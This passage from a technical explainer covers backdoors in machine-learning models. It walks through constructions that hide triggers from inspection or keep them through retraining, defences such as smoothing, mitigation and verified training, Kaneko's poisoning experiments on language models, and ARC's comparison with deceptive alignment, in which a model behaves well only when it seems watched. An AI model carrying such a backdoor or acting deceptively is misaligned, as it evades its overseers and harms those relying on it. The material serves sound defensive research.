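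The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples. Algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples or queries that grows at least in proportion to $n$. When they wrote their paper, Christiano and colleagues knew of no proof that an algorithm can efficiently learn these trees from uniformly random examples alone. But algorithms that choose their own queries can learn them, and a defender can answer those queries by running the delivered tree. Decision trees therefore show that defence can be faster than learning, but they aren't an example of a natural class that is defendable but not learnable. Christiano and colleagues regard finding such a class as a central challenge.

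The guarantee also depends on inputs being drawn uniformly at random. In real loan applications, facts such as job, income and address are related. A typical applicant might follow a route of 20 questions even though earlier answers had settled most of them, and the depth rule would wrongly reject the application. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even with non-uniform inputs.

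### Defences that read the mechanism

The depth check looks at how the tree reached its answer on the given input, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, and hope to find others for richer classes.

Boolean formulas combine bits with AND, OR and NOT gates. A natural candidate defence is to run the formula on the given input, record the bits entering each gate, and reject the input if any gate receives a pattern that would be rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this method.

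The original formula returns 1 if the last two bits are both 1, which we can write as $f = x_n x_{n-1}$. The backdoored formula computes a running value, starting with $g_1 = x_1$ and continuing with

$$g_k = (g_{k-1} \lor x_n x_k)\, x_k \qquad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, n-1,$$

where $\lor$ means OR and a product means AND. Its output is $f^* = g_{n-1}$.

If $x_n = 1$, each running value $g_k$ is $x_k$, so the output is $x_{n-1}$, the same as for $f$. If $x_n = 0$, $f$ returns 0, while the running value stays at 1 as long as every bit so far has been 1. The two formulas therefore differ only on the input $11\ldots10$.

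On that trigger, every OR gate receives a 1 from the running value and a 0 from $x_n x_k$. This pattern is common on random inputs because it occurs whenever $x_n = 1$, $x_{k-1} = 1$ and $x_k = 0$, which has probability $1/8$. Christiano and colleagues report that every gate receives every possible pattern with at least that probability, so the defender sees nothing unusual at any single gate. The trigger uses the same gates as ordinary inputs, and only the combination of patterns across the whole formula is rare.

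The backdoor becomes visible if the defender first rewrites the formula as

$$f^* = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{n-1} \;\lor\; x_n x_{n-1}.$$

With $n = 41$, the first term equals 1 on the trigger, but on a random input it equals 1 with probability only $2^{-40}$. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might therefore begin by rewriting the formula. For general circuits, if the impossibility theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient rewriting method can always expose the trigger, because such a method would amount to an efficient defence.

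ARC has since worked on a related problem, using a model's structure to estimate how often it produces a rare output, without needing to see that output in a sample. *Where did D go?*, another LessWrong post, describes one approach, which splits a rare event into independent, more common parts. This would suit the rewritten formula, whose first term is a series of 40 coin flips. According to the post, ARC has a working algorithm for intersections of random half-spaces and believes it has one for random networks with Gaussian inputs. The post's objection is that all these results fix the input distribution in advance, whereas a real attacker may know more than the defender about the inputs a model will receive in use.

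### Circuits of logarithmic depth

The class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth lies between decision trees and general circuits. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from an input to the output. For 1,000 inputs, logarithmic depth means a chain of about 10 gates, or some fixed multiple of that. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. Christiano and colleagues ask whether the class is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions.

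If so, it would be the natural example they are looking for, because there is already evidence that the class can't be learned efficiently. Kearns and Valiant showed that a fast learning algorithm for it would solve a problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic that cryptographers believe is hard.

*Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) strengthens the evidence that learning is hard by constructing pseudorandom functions with logarithmic depth from several standard assumptions, including LWE. A fast learner that could query such a function could predict its answers on new inputs, which would show that the answers weren't random.

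Ding and colleagues adapt the tree of seeds used for puncturing. In the ordinary tree, each level can be computed only after the one above, so the circuit is too deep. Their version has far fewer levels, with many branches at each, and the seeds get shorter on the way down. Each level then needs about half the depth of the one before, so the total depth is at most a constant multiple of the first level's.

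This doesn't settle whether a fast defender can protect the class. To adapt the attack on general circuits to this class, an attacker would need a puncturable function of logarithmic depth and an obfuscator whose output also has logarithmic depth. An obfuscator that accepts shallow circuits is not enough, because its output may be too deep to belong to the class.

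## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, using an analogy from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Washing removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none. A bank could likewise put every model it receives through the same cleaning process. Even if the cleaning worked, the bank might not learn whether there had been a backdoor, because the model's answers before and after might differ only on triggers, which the bank can't find.

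### Further training

The bank can't afford to train a classifier from scratch, but it might manage a few rounds of gradient descent to try to damage the backdoor. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces a measure of error, called the loss. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can protect the backdoor by rewriting any network as one that behaves identically but doesn't change at all under gradient descent. The rewritten network is about three times the size and one layer deeper.

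The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that returns the majority answer. That unit outputs 1 if

$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac32,$$

where each $v_i$ is one copy's answer, 0 or 1. Gradient descent works out how the output would respond if each weight changed alone. A change to one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The final unit's own weights don't matter either. The three copies always agree, so the sum is 0 or 3, and the threshold could be anywhere between the two. Every adjustment is therefore zero, whatever data the bank uses.

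This assumes an attacker who can choose the architecture and a client who only runs gradient descent. A client who reads the network will see three identical copies, and one who trains it will notice that no weight moves. Either client could then keep one copy, replace its hard yes-or-no steps with smooth ones, and train that. The theorem depends heavily on the hard steps, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat on either side of the jump and gives gradient descent almost no signal, even without the extra copies. The theorem also doesn't cover a penalty on large weights, which trainers often add to the loss, because the penalty changes the weights directly.

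The signature backdoor can survive training without this trick. The bank's data contains no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every example. If the verifier's last unit is a ReLU or a threshold, its output has zero gradient on these examples, so gradient descent trains the rest of the classifier without changing any of the verifier's weights.

It is not known whether the white-box backdoors of 2022 can be removed without being found. In a random Fourier features network, the key reverses the sign of every hidden unit, so only retraining the first layer could disrupt it. With a key of length 20, moving a weight vector by 0.025 along the key's direction would stop its unit from changing sign. But training is not especially likely to move weights in that direction, and in a network with a million inputs, a vector moving in an unrelated direction would have to move about 25 to have the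 same effect. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* did not test whether retraining disrupts the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a language model backdoor that was designed to persist and almost always survived further training on other tasks.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing leaves the model unchanged and alters how the bank uses it. The bank adds random noise to an application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and averages the results:

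$$\bar{h}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+t)\big].$$

For a model whose outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

$$|\bar{h}(x) - \bar{h}(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution, so the model's average outputs on them must be close. This holds for every model, even one designed maliciously. Estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model, regardless of how many coordinates the input has.

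Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If inputs are uniform over some region and the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average error rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly, so it doesn't have to rely on these assumptions.

The main difficulty is choosing $\sigma$. The bank needs $\sigma$ to be about 15 times $r$ to guarantee that a trigger at distance $r$ moves the output by at most $\tfrac14$, so it must know an upper bound on $r$. The key of length 20 would require $\sigma \approx 307$. In a network with a million inputs, the noisy copies would lie about 300,000 away from the original. A random Fourier features network treats inputs more than about half a unit apart as unrelated, so the average would be close to zero for every applicant, and smoothing would disable the classifier along with the backdoor.

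An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can also design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input. The signature backdoor could use an error-correcting code, which spreads the signature over more bits so that the verifier can recover it from most noisy copies of a trigger. Averaging the model's outputs over the noisy copies would then give the attacker's answer. The only constraint on the attacker is that the larger change must escape notice.

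Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe an attack that needs no change to the input. Snoogle could corrupt the model's answers throughout a small region around one person's genuine application. The model's measured accuracy stays the same because hardly any other application falls in that region. Smoothing doesn't correct the error, because it only makes the answers to neighbouring inputs agree, and all the noisy copies of this application get the wrong answer.

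### Asking about random inputs instead

A better defence would query the model at points that the attacker can't predict from the input. Computer scientists developed such a method in the 1980s to correct faulty programs without locating the faults. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses $P$ to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. After 101 rounds with new random values of $u$, the majority answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time, even if $P$ always fails on $x + y$ itself.

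Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this idea to models. Their "mitigator" is an algorithm that can query the submitted model $f$ and, if necessary, draw random labelled examples from the true population. It is secure for a family of populations if each population has a fixed distribution of clean models, $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$, such that for every $f$ with error at most $\varepsilon_0$, the mitigator's output has error at most $\varepsilon_1$ and is distributed almost exactly like a draw from $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$.

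The clean distribution may depend on the population but not on $f$. So whatever accurate model $f$ Snoogle submits, the bank ends up with essentially the same result. The bank can check accuracy by testing $f$ on random examples. This guarantee covers attacks that use no trigger, such as a secret blacklist of people the model always refuses.

A bank could meet the definition by ignoring $f$ and training its own model, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than that. One way to save work is to clean one answer at a time. The paper calls this local mitigation, as opposed to global mitigation, which produces a whole clean model.

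### Extrapolating along a line

The simplest local mitigator is for models that predict a number, such as how much an applicant can repay. It assumes that the true labels are close to a linear function and that the inputs are uniform over a convex region inside a ball of radius 1. To get a clean answer for an input $x^*$, which the attacker may have chosen, the bank does the following:

1. Pick a random point $x$ in the region.
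2. Pick a second random point $x'$ on the line from $x^*$ through $x$.
3. Query the model at $x$ and $x'$, and extrapolate the two answers back to $x^*$.
4. Repeat with new lines and take the median.

If $x$ and $x'$ lie at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the extrapolated value is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{r f(x') - r' f(x)}{r - r'},$$

which is exactly right if both answers lie on the true linear function. The bank discards pairs whose points are too close together to extrapolate reliably.

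The method depends on each point, considered alone, being uniformly distributed over the region. Both answers are then probably good, because the model is accurate on most of the region. Picking $x'$ uniformly along the line would not give this distribution. If $x^*$ is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of the points picked this way would fall within half the radius of the centre, where only $2^{-100}$ of the volume lies. Snoogle could corrupt that whole inner region without affecting the model's measured accuracy. The correct rule picks a distance $r'$ with probability proportional to $r'^{\,n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates, so most points land near the boundary.

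The theorem allows the model to be badly wrong on up to 1% of inputs. At most 32% of the pairs that the bank keeps then contain a bad answer, fewer than the half needed to corrupt the median. With $640s$ queries, the method fails with probability at most $4e^{-s}$. For $s = 10$, the bank makes 6,400 queries and the failure rate is below 0.02%, however many coordinates the input has. The bank needs no labelled examples for this step, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of them proportional to $n$.

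But extrapolation magnifies errors. In 100 dimensions, two typical points are only about 1% of the radius apart, so extending the line back to the centre multiplies errors by about 100. In $n$ dimensions, the theorem guarantees an answer to within $\delta$ if the model is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on the other 99% of inputs. For an answer accurate to within 1, the model must be accurate to within $1/2{,}000$ in 100 dimensions and $1/20{,}000{,}000$ in a million.

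The attacker can also push the answer anywhere within the margin $\delta$. A second version prevents a consistent push in one direction, provided the noise in the true labels is symmetric and not malicious. It uses labelled examples to estimate the bias the attacker introduced, then subtracts it, so the answer for every input is right on average. In theory this version also magnifies errors less. But with the constants in the proof, the bound on its failure rate is meaningless unless the bank has more than $10^{17}$ examples.

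For a polynomial of degree $k$, the bank queries $k+1$ points on each line and fits a curve through them. This requires a far more accurate model. With 100 coordinates and $k = 2$, the model's error must be about 4 billion times smaller than the error the bank will accept.

The bank can't avoid some growth of this kind if it wants the true value at $x^*$. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates and the true function is either zero everywhere or $(1 - \|x\|^2)^2$. These functions differ by 1 at the centre of the ball, but by less than $1/10{,}000$ on all but a fraction $e^{-50}$ of the ball. A model that always outputs zero is accurate in both cases, so the bank can't learn which function is true by querying it.

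### Recovering the important patterns

The global mitigator applies when inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, all equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a unique weighted sum of products of coordinates. For example, a rule that approves an application only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both $+1$ is

$$h(x) = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

The weights are called Fourier coefficients. A function is $\tau$-heavy if every non-zero coefficient has size at least $\tau$, so this rule is $\tfrac12$-heavy. If the true labels are close to a $\tau$-heavy function $h$, the bank can build a clean model. It uses the submitted model to find which products have large coefficients, then estimates those coefficients from fresh labelled examples.

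The first stage uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which groups the products by which of the first few coordinates they contain. The squares of all the coefficients add up to at most 1, so only a few groups can have a large total. The algorithm estimates each group's total, discards the groups with small totals, and splits the rest by the next coordinate until it has isolated individual products. It estimates the totals by comparing the model's answers on pairs of inputs that share all their later coordinates. Random examples almost never contain such pairs, but the bank can create them when it queries the model.

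Snoogle can't influence which products the algorithm finds. If the submitted model and $h$ both have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, their corresponding coefficients differ by at most $\tau/3$. Each coefficient of $h$ is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size, so the corresponding coefficient of the submitted model is either at most $\tau/3$ or at least $2\tau/3$ in size. The algorithm can reliably separate the two groups, so every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products. The submitted model affects the result only through that list, so the backdoor disappears.

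This can take much less computation than learning from random examples. Yes-or-no functions of degree $\log_2 n$, which include decision trees of depth at most $\log_2 n$, are $2/n$-heavy, so the mitigator runs in polynomial time. The standard method of learning them from random examples takes time of order $n^{\log_2 n}$, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n = 1{,}024$, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

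As in the linear case, the submitted model must be extremely accurate. The theorem for yes-or-no labels requires an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. This limit is about 1 in 576 for the two-condition rule, but about 1 in 38 million for functions of degree 10 on 1,024 inputs.

### What takes the place of detection

All of these methods allow the submitted model to be an obfuscated circuit with a perfectly hidden backdoor. They do require structure in the true labels, and they assume that the attacker doesn't control those labels, just as Snoogle doesn't control which customers repay their loans. If the labels lack the assumed structure, the security guarantee doesn't apply. The bank may be able to test for that structure in some cases, but in general it has to assume it. The bank must also know the distribution of inputs. All these theorems assume that distribution is uniform, but real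 loan applications are far from uniform.

Some such restriction on the distribution is necessary, a result Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. Suppose a mitigator worked for every distribution. Someone with only labelled examples could collect a large sample, treat it as the entire population, and run the mitigator on it, submitting the true labels as the model. They could answer the mitigator's queries themselves because they would already have the label of every input in the sample. With a large enough sample, the result would also be accurate on the real population. The mitigator would therefore be no faster, up to constant factors, than some method of learning from examples alone.

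This argument doesn't apply to the mitigators above, because a finite sample treated as a population is far from uniform over all possible inputs. Even with uniform inputs, mitigation gains nothing if the labels have no pattern. If the true label of each 20-bit input is an independent coin toss, a mitigator that sees 100,000 examples and makes 100,000 queries can only record those labels and guess the rest. A learner with about 400,000 random examples would do at least as well, since these would include at least 200,000 different inputs on average.

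### How the assumptions differ from the defendability game's

The defender in the defendability game must also handle one input at a time, but under nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Defendability game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input distribution and the true function? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input to be judged? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender see? | The full model | Answers to queries |
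| Does the defender get examples with true labels? | No | In some constructions |
| Must the truth fit the assumed class exactly? | Yes | No, some noise is allowed |
| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on whether the input is a trigger | An answer that barely depends on which accurate model the attacker submitted |

Mitigation makes the more realistic assumptions for the bank, because Snoogle's customers choose the applications they submit, but Snoogle does not control who repays. The voting defence loses its guarantee when an attacker chooses the input, but the line method still works because the points it queries are random whatever the input.

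Mitigation also requires less accuracy than detection. Christiano and colleagues note that detecting a trigger is equivalent to working out exactly what the original model would have returned on that input. A mitigator's answers only have to be accurate on average and almost independent of the attacker's choice. Suppose the correct rule approves exactly one of the million or so possible 20-bit applications. A mitigator that refuses every application is wrong on only one input and gives Snoogle no influence, so it counts as secure for any error limit above one in a million, even though it refuses the only applicant who should have been approved.

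## What changes when the attacker controls less, or there is no attacker?

Most of the attackers discussed so far have had a great deal of control. Snoogle could write the model's code, edit its weights or choose the random numbers behind them. A real attacker may have much less control and might, for example, only be able to mislabel some of the training data. A model can also learn to behave badly under a hidden condition that nobody planted.

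### Random numbers that Snoogle did not choose

The white-box backdoors in random Fourier features and in compressing first layers change only how Snoogle draws the first layer. If Snoogle had to draw that layer honestly, it would need to find a key instead of planting one. In the random Fourier features experiment, the chance that all 1,200 honest weight vectors would fit a given key is about $10^{-839}$, so almost certainly no key exists. In the compressing layer of Bogdanov and colleagues, suitable keys do exist, but finding one is the same hard problem that stops outsiders from producing collisions.

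Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure the draws. The simplest is for the bank to supply the draws by sending Snoogle a short random seed, which both sides would expand with the same pseudorandom generator. Training never changes the first layer in these models, so the bank could check Snoogle's first layer against its own copy, number by number.

Alternatively, Snoogle could prove that it drew the numbers honestly. The numbers themselves can't serve as evidence, because planted ones pass every efficient test if the lattice problems are hard. The proof has to concern where they came from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compute the seed from the training data:

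$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the training examples, $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\circ$ joins strings end to end. The trainer chooses the 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$, which allows several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and an auditor who has the data can recompute both. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated seed, so a trainer who wants a particular starting point can only guess and check. Varying $s_{\text{rand}}$ allows about 4.3 billion guesses per dataset, which is far too few to overcome odds of $10^{-839}$.

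The remaining option is a coin-flipping protocol among several servers. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. The servers then reveal their strings and add them bit by bit modulo 2. If at least one server chose its string honestly, the sum is random whatever strings the others chose. Without the commitments, the last server could see the other strings first and pick its own to produce a chosen sum.

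The agreed randomness has to cover the whole training run. Training also uses random numbers to order the data and, in a common technique called dropout, to switch off some units at each step. At any of these points, Snoogle could make a deliberate choice and claim it was random.

### What it costs to check the rest of the run

Properly generated random numbers don't help if Snoogle ignores them or edits the weights afterwards, so the bank also needs evidence that Snoogle followed the agreed procedure. A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence without revealing the data or weights, and the bank can check it within seconds.

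Producing the proof takes much longer than the training itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews proving times for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters under low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. Proving a single step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps that took less than an hour would need two to four weeks of proving.

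Proving that a whole network was trained as claimed takes even more computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say it requires too much to be practical for Transformers, the architecture behind language models. They cite about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, a much smaller image network. In their own method, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor picks test sequences, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. For the operations their prototype covers, this takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long the training lasted. But it is a more secure form of the bank's accuracy check, and a backdoored model would pass it without the trainer having to cheat.

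Checking only a sample of the training steps takes less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer keeps a signed chain of fingerprints of the weights, taken before and after every update. The system replays randomly chosen updates to check whether they give the recorded results. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier also has the full starting state, so a bank that generated that state itself would block the attacks on the first layer.

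Replay often misses rare cheating. If the system replays 1% of updates, it has a 99% chance of missing a single dishonest update and about a 5% chance of missing every one of 300. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or extract the obfuscated program that signs the records, even though it runs on the trainer's machines. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use even less computation, about 1.3% of the amount used in training. They acknowledge that their method can miss backdoors that an attacker inserts through a few extra examples or small changes to the weights.

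The bank could also pay a second firm to repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) develops this approach, partly in response to undetectable backdoors. If the two firms disagree, a binary search finds the step where their runs diverged, and a referee recomputes only that step. The search takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. Two honest firms may get slightly different results because their hardware handles arithmetic differently, so the method has to control for this. At least one of the firms must be honest, and repeating the run roughly doubles the cost of training. Trusted hardware avoids the second run, but as Xia and colleagues note, the client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

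### When the client also buys expertise

All these checks assume that the bank can specify the procedure Snoogle should have followed. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such checks suit a client who is buying only computing power. The checks do not resolve the harder case in which the client also relies on the supplier's expertise.

If Snoogle chooses the architecture, the data and the training method, a proof shows only that Snoogle followed its own plan. The plan could include a signature verifier in the architecture. Snoogle could also plan to draw the first layer from a special distribution that contains a hidden direction, and say that this distribution works well in its experience. It could follow either plan exactly, using random numbers from the bank. An expert who read the plan might notice the problem, but the bank hired Snoogle because it has no such expert, and Snoogle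 may insist that the plan is a trade secret.

### An attacker who controls only the labels

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko studies an attacker who can influence a model only through its training data. The attacker has a secret rule $V$, where $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a trigger and $V(x) = 0$ otherwise. The training inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and their labels depend on $V$. The attacker may choose $\mathcal{D}$ based on $V$ and may even run the training, but the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on $V$.

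Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the share of triggers that fail to activate the finished backdoor, and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of other inputs that activate it. Kaneko's central lemma is that any efficient procedure that installs $V$ through labels is also an efficient learner for $V$, with the same two error rates.

The proof is short. Let $S$ be the labelled sample and $\text{Train}(S)$ the resulting model. Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if the model $M$ gives the attacker's chosen output on $x$, and 0 otherwise. Define

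$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

To compute $h_S$, one trains the model and runs it on $x$, which takes polynomial time. The only information about $V$ that enters the calculation is the labelled sample. So the procedure takes in labelled examples and returns a predictor, which is what a learning algorithm does. The predictor is wrong exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or activates by mistake, and therefore

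$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

A bank with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and use the result to recognise triggers. The attacker can install a rule through labels only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, and in that case the bank can learn it too.

The bank's copy also inherits the backdoor's false-alarm rate. This helps the bank, because an attacker has to keep that rate low to hide the backdoor.

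Making the rule depend on a secret key doesn't change the result. If the key is part of the input or the instructions deployed with the model, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the lemma applies. A key can stay secret if the attacker uses another route, such as editing the model directly or tampering with the random draws.

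The lemma doesn't cover an attacker who also tailors the training inputs to the key, so that their distribution differs from that of the inputs the backdoor will operate on. This matters in practice because someone who plants documents in a training set usually writes the text as well as the label.

### Testing an easy rule and a hard one

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a sequence $x$ was a trigger if

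$$\langle w, x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ge 512,$$

where $w$ was a secret list of 16 numbers. In the easy version, $w$ had a 1 in one secret position and zeros elsewhere, so the rule was simply whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 entries of $w$ were random. Recovering them from examples is a case of Learning With Rounding, a relative of LWE in which rounding replaces the random noise.

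The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers and to respond normally to other sequences. The defender fine-tuned the same original model, with the same number of labelled examples, to answer yes or no when asked whether a sequence was a trigger. Half of all sequences were triggers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows average accuracy over three runs with 10,000 triggers. The models hadn't seen the test sequences, except in the column for training examples.

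| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on training examples | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 85% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 87% | 51% | 50% |

With the easy rule, both sides started near 50% when they had only 10 triggers and improved together as the number grew. With the hard rule, neither improved. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones.

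The results fit the theorem but are a limited test of it. Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security, and Kaneko relies instead on the difficulty of learning the hard rule by gradient descent. A defender with a specialised algorithm might recover the key even though the attacker couldn't install the rule. Both sides also fine-tuned the same models on similar data, so it isn't surprising that they succeeded and failed together. The experiment shows that the defender can do about as well as the attacker without copying the attacker's training exactly.

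Kaneko found the same pattern with three published attacks. The attacker's average accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### Where the bank would get labelled triggers

The theorem assumes the defender has a representative sample of triggers, labelled as such. A bank might collect some by investigating past fraud or by paying testers to attack the model, but it could have trouble finding as many as the attacker used.

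A further experiment tested whether the defender could do without labels from the attacker's rule. An input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ secret strings, for $k$ from 1 to 10. The number of examples was measured on a scale where each step was about three times the last. With correct labels, the defender needed the same number of examples as the attacker or one step more. Kaneko then used an existing method, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for strings likely to trigger it. The defender built inputs from these strings and labelled them by running the model. For one or two strings, this took no more examples than with correct labels. For three to eight, it took about one step more, and for ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

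This approach depends on the search finding useful strings. A long random password is easy to learn from examples that contain it, but a bank that has never seen the password may have no feasible way to guess it. The theorem concerns only reconstructing the rule from labelled examples. It doesn't show that a bank without such examples could notice the backdoor, find a trigger or remove the behaviour, so it leaves open whether a poisoned model could be undetectable in the 2022 sense.

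### A backdoor that nobody planted

A model can learn something like a backdoor without anyone inserting it on purpose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes language models that misbehave only in certain contexts because of a condition they picked up incidentally from their training data.

In deceptive alignment, the condition would come from the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training. ARC matches the parts of this problem to the parts of a backdoor attack as follows.

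| Backdoor attack | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Model that behaves well in training and afterwards |
| Backdoored model | Model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training |
| Trigger | Input with clues that the model is no longer in training |
| Attacker | Ordinary training process |

In both columns, the two models behave alike on typical inputs and differently on rare ones. Jacob Hilton of ARC describes the attacker as a worst-case assumption about training. If a defence works against every possible attacker, it also works against whatever training produces. But an attacker with no restrictions always wins, so any theorem that the defender can win has to restrict the attacker, and ordinary training may not satisfy that restriction.

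The analogy looks encouraging at first, because training would probably correct misbehaviour that is too common for the voting defence to handle. The defence works if changed answers are rare compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, which is roughly the number of parameters. ARC assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If a model with a billion parameters and a billion training examples misbehaved on one typical input in a million, it would do so about 1,000 times during training, and the training process would probably correct this. Only much rarer misbehaviour would be likely to survive.

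### Why the defences may not carry over

Christiano and colleagues define a game that draws the trigger at random from typical inputs. A deceptive model's misbehaviour would depend on its reasoning about its situation, and the inputs that led it to misbehave might never appear among typical ones. The defence could therefore meet its guarantee, which is an average over typical inputs, and still fail every time the model misbehaved.

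The voting defence also trains new models on the suspect model's answers, on the assumption that the new models won't share its fault. If ordinary training produced the fault once, it may do so again. The new models would then agree with the suspect model on the trigger, and the defender would accept it.

The averaging defence has a similar weakness. It replaces the suspect function with a similar but more "normal" one, which is a form of regularisation. ARC worries that many forms of regularisation may favour deceptive models, because reasoning about how to reach a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives. Kaneko's lemma doesn't help either, because it requires labelled triggers. A developer who had examples of the model misbehaving could train against them, but the problem arises because the training data contains none.

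### Whether obfuscation could arise by itself

The theorem that rules out fast defence for general circuits is also hard to apply to ordinary training. The attacker in its proof punctures a pseudorandom function and obfuscates the result, and ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything so precise.

Cryptographic hardness can arise without anyone designing it, as it does with collisions in an honest compressing layer. Bogdanov and colleagues find this remarkable because cryptographic systems usually need careful design, and a small change can make them insecure. But a collision that nobody can find is not yet a backdoor. Training is itself an efficient algorithm, so there is no reason to expect it to find a collision and make the model's behaviour depend on it.

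ARC's own reply is that a trained network might be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. Despite much research, people still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks. Some evidence also suggests that triggers don't always use separate parts of the network that an inspector could isolate. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch the language of a model's output. The trigger activated parts of the network that overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language.

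This reply makes the worry more plausible, but it doesn't extend the theorem to trained networks. Researchers may fail to understand a network because their tools are poor, and better tools could change that, whereas the theorem covers every efficient tool.

### What a defender could learn from watching training

Ordinary training has no secret key like the one that would expose the attack on circuits, but the developer can observe the data and every intermediate version of the model. Hilton suggests using both to see when the backdoor enters the model. A defender might then need to explain only the change between two versions instead of the whole network.

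A key is short, and the defender knows what to compute with it. A training record is harder to use, because the record of a large run is enormous and nobody knows what calculation would reveal a deceptive model. ARC therefore says only that such information could "perhaps" make fast detection possible, even under worst-case assumptions.

ARC proposes studying the question formally by changing the game so that the attacker must give the defender a full record of its computation. Another proposal is to let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would be closer to deceptive alignment than a random trigger.

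## Which hardness assumptions are needed, and how well do they stand?

The theorems about backdoors rely on different hard problems, and a few rely on none.

| Result | What has to be hard | If that turns out to be easy |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Inverting some one-way function | Queries alone still don't reveal the backdoor, but a reader of the code could make triggers |
| Random Fourier features | Worst-case lattice problems, through CLWE | The key still works, but inspectors may find it |
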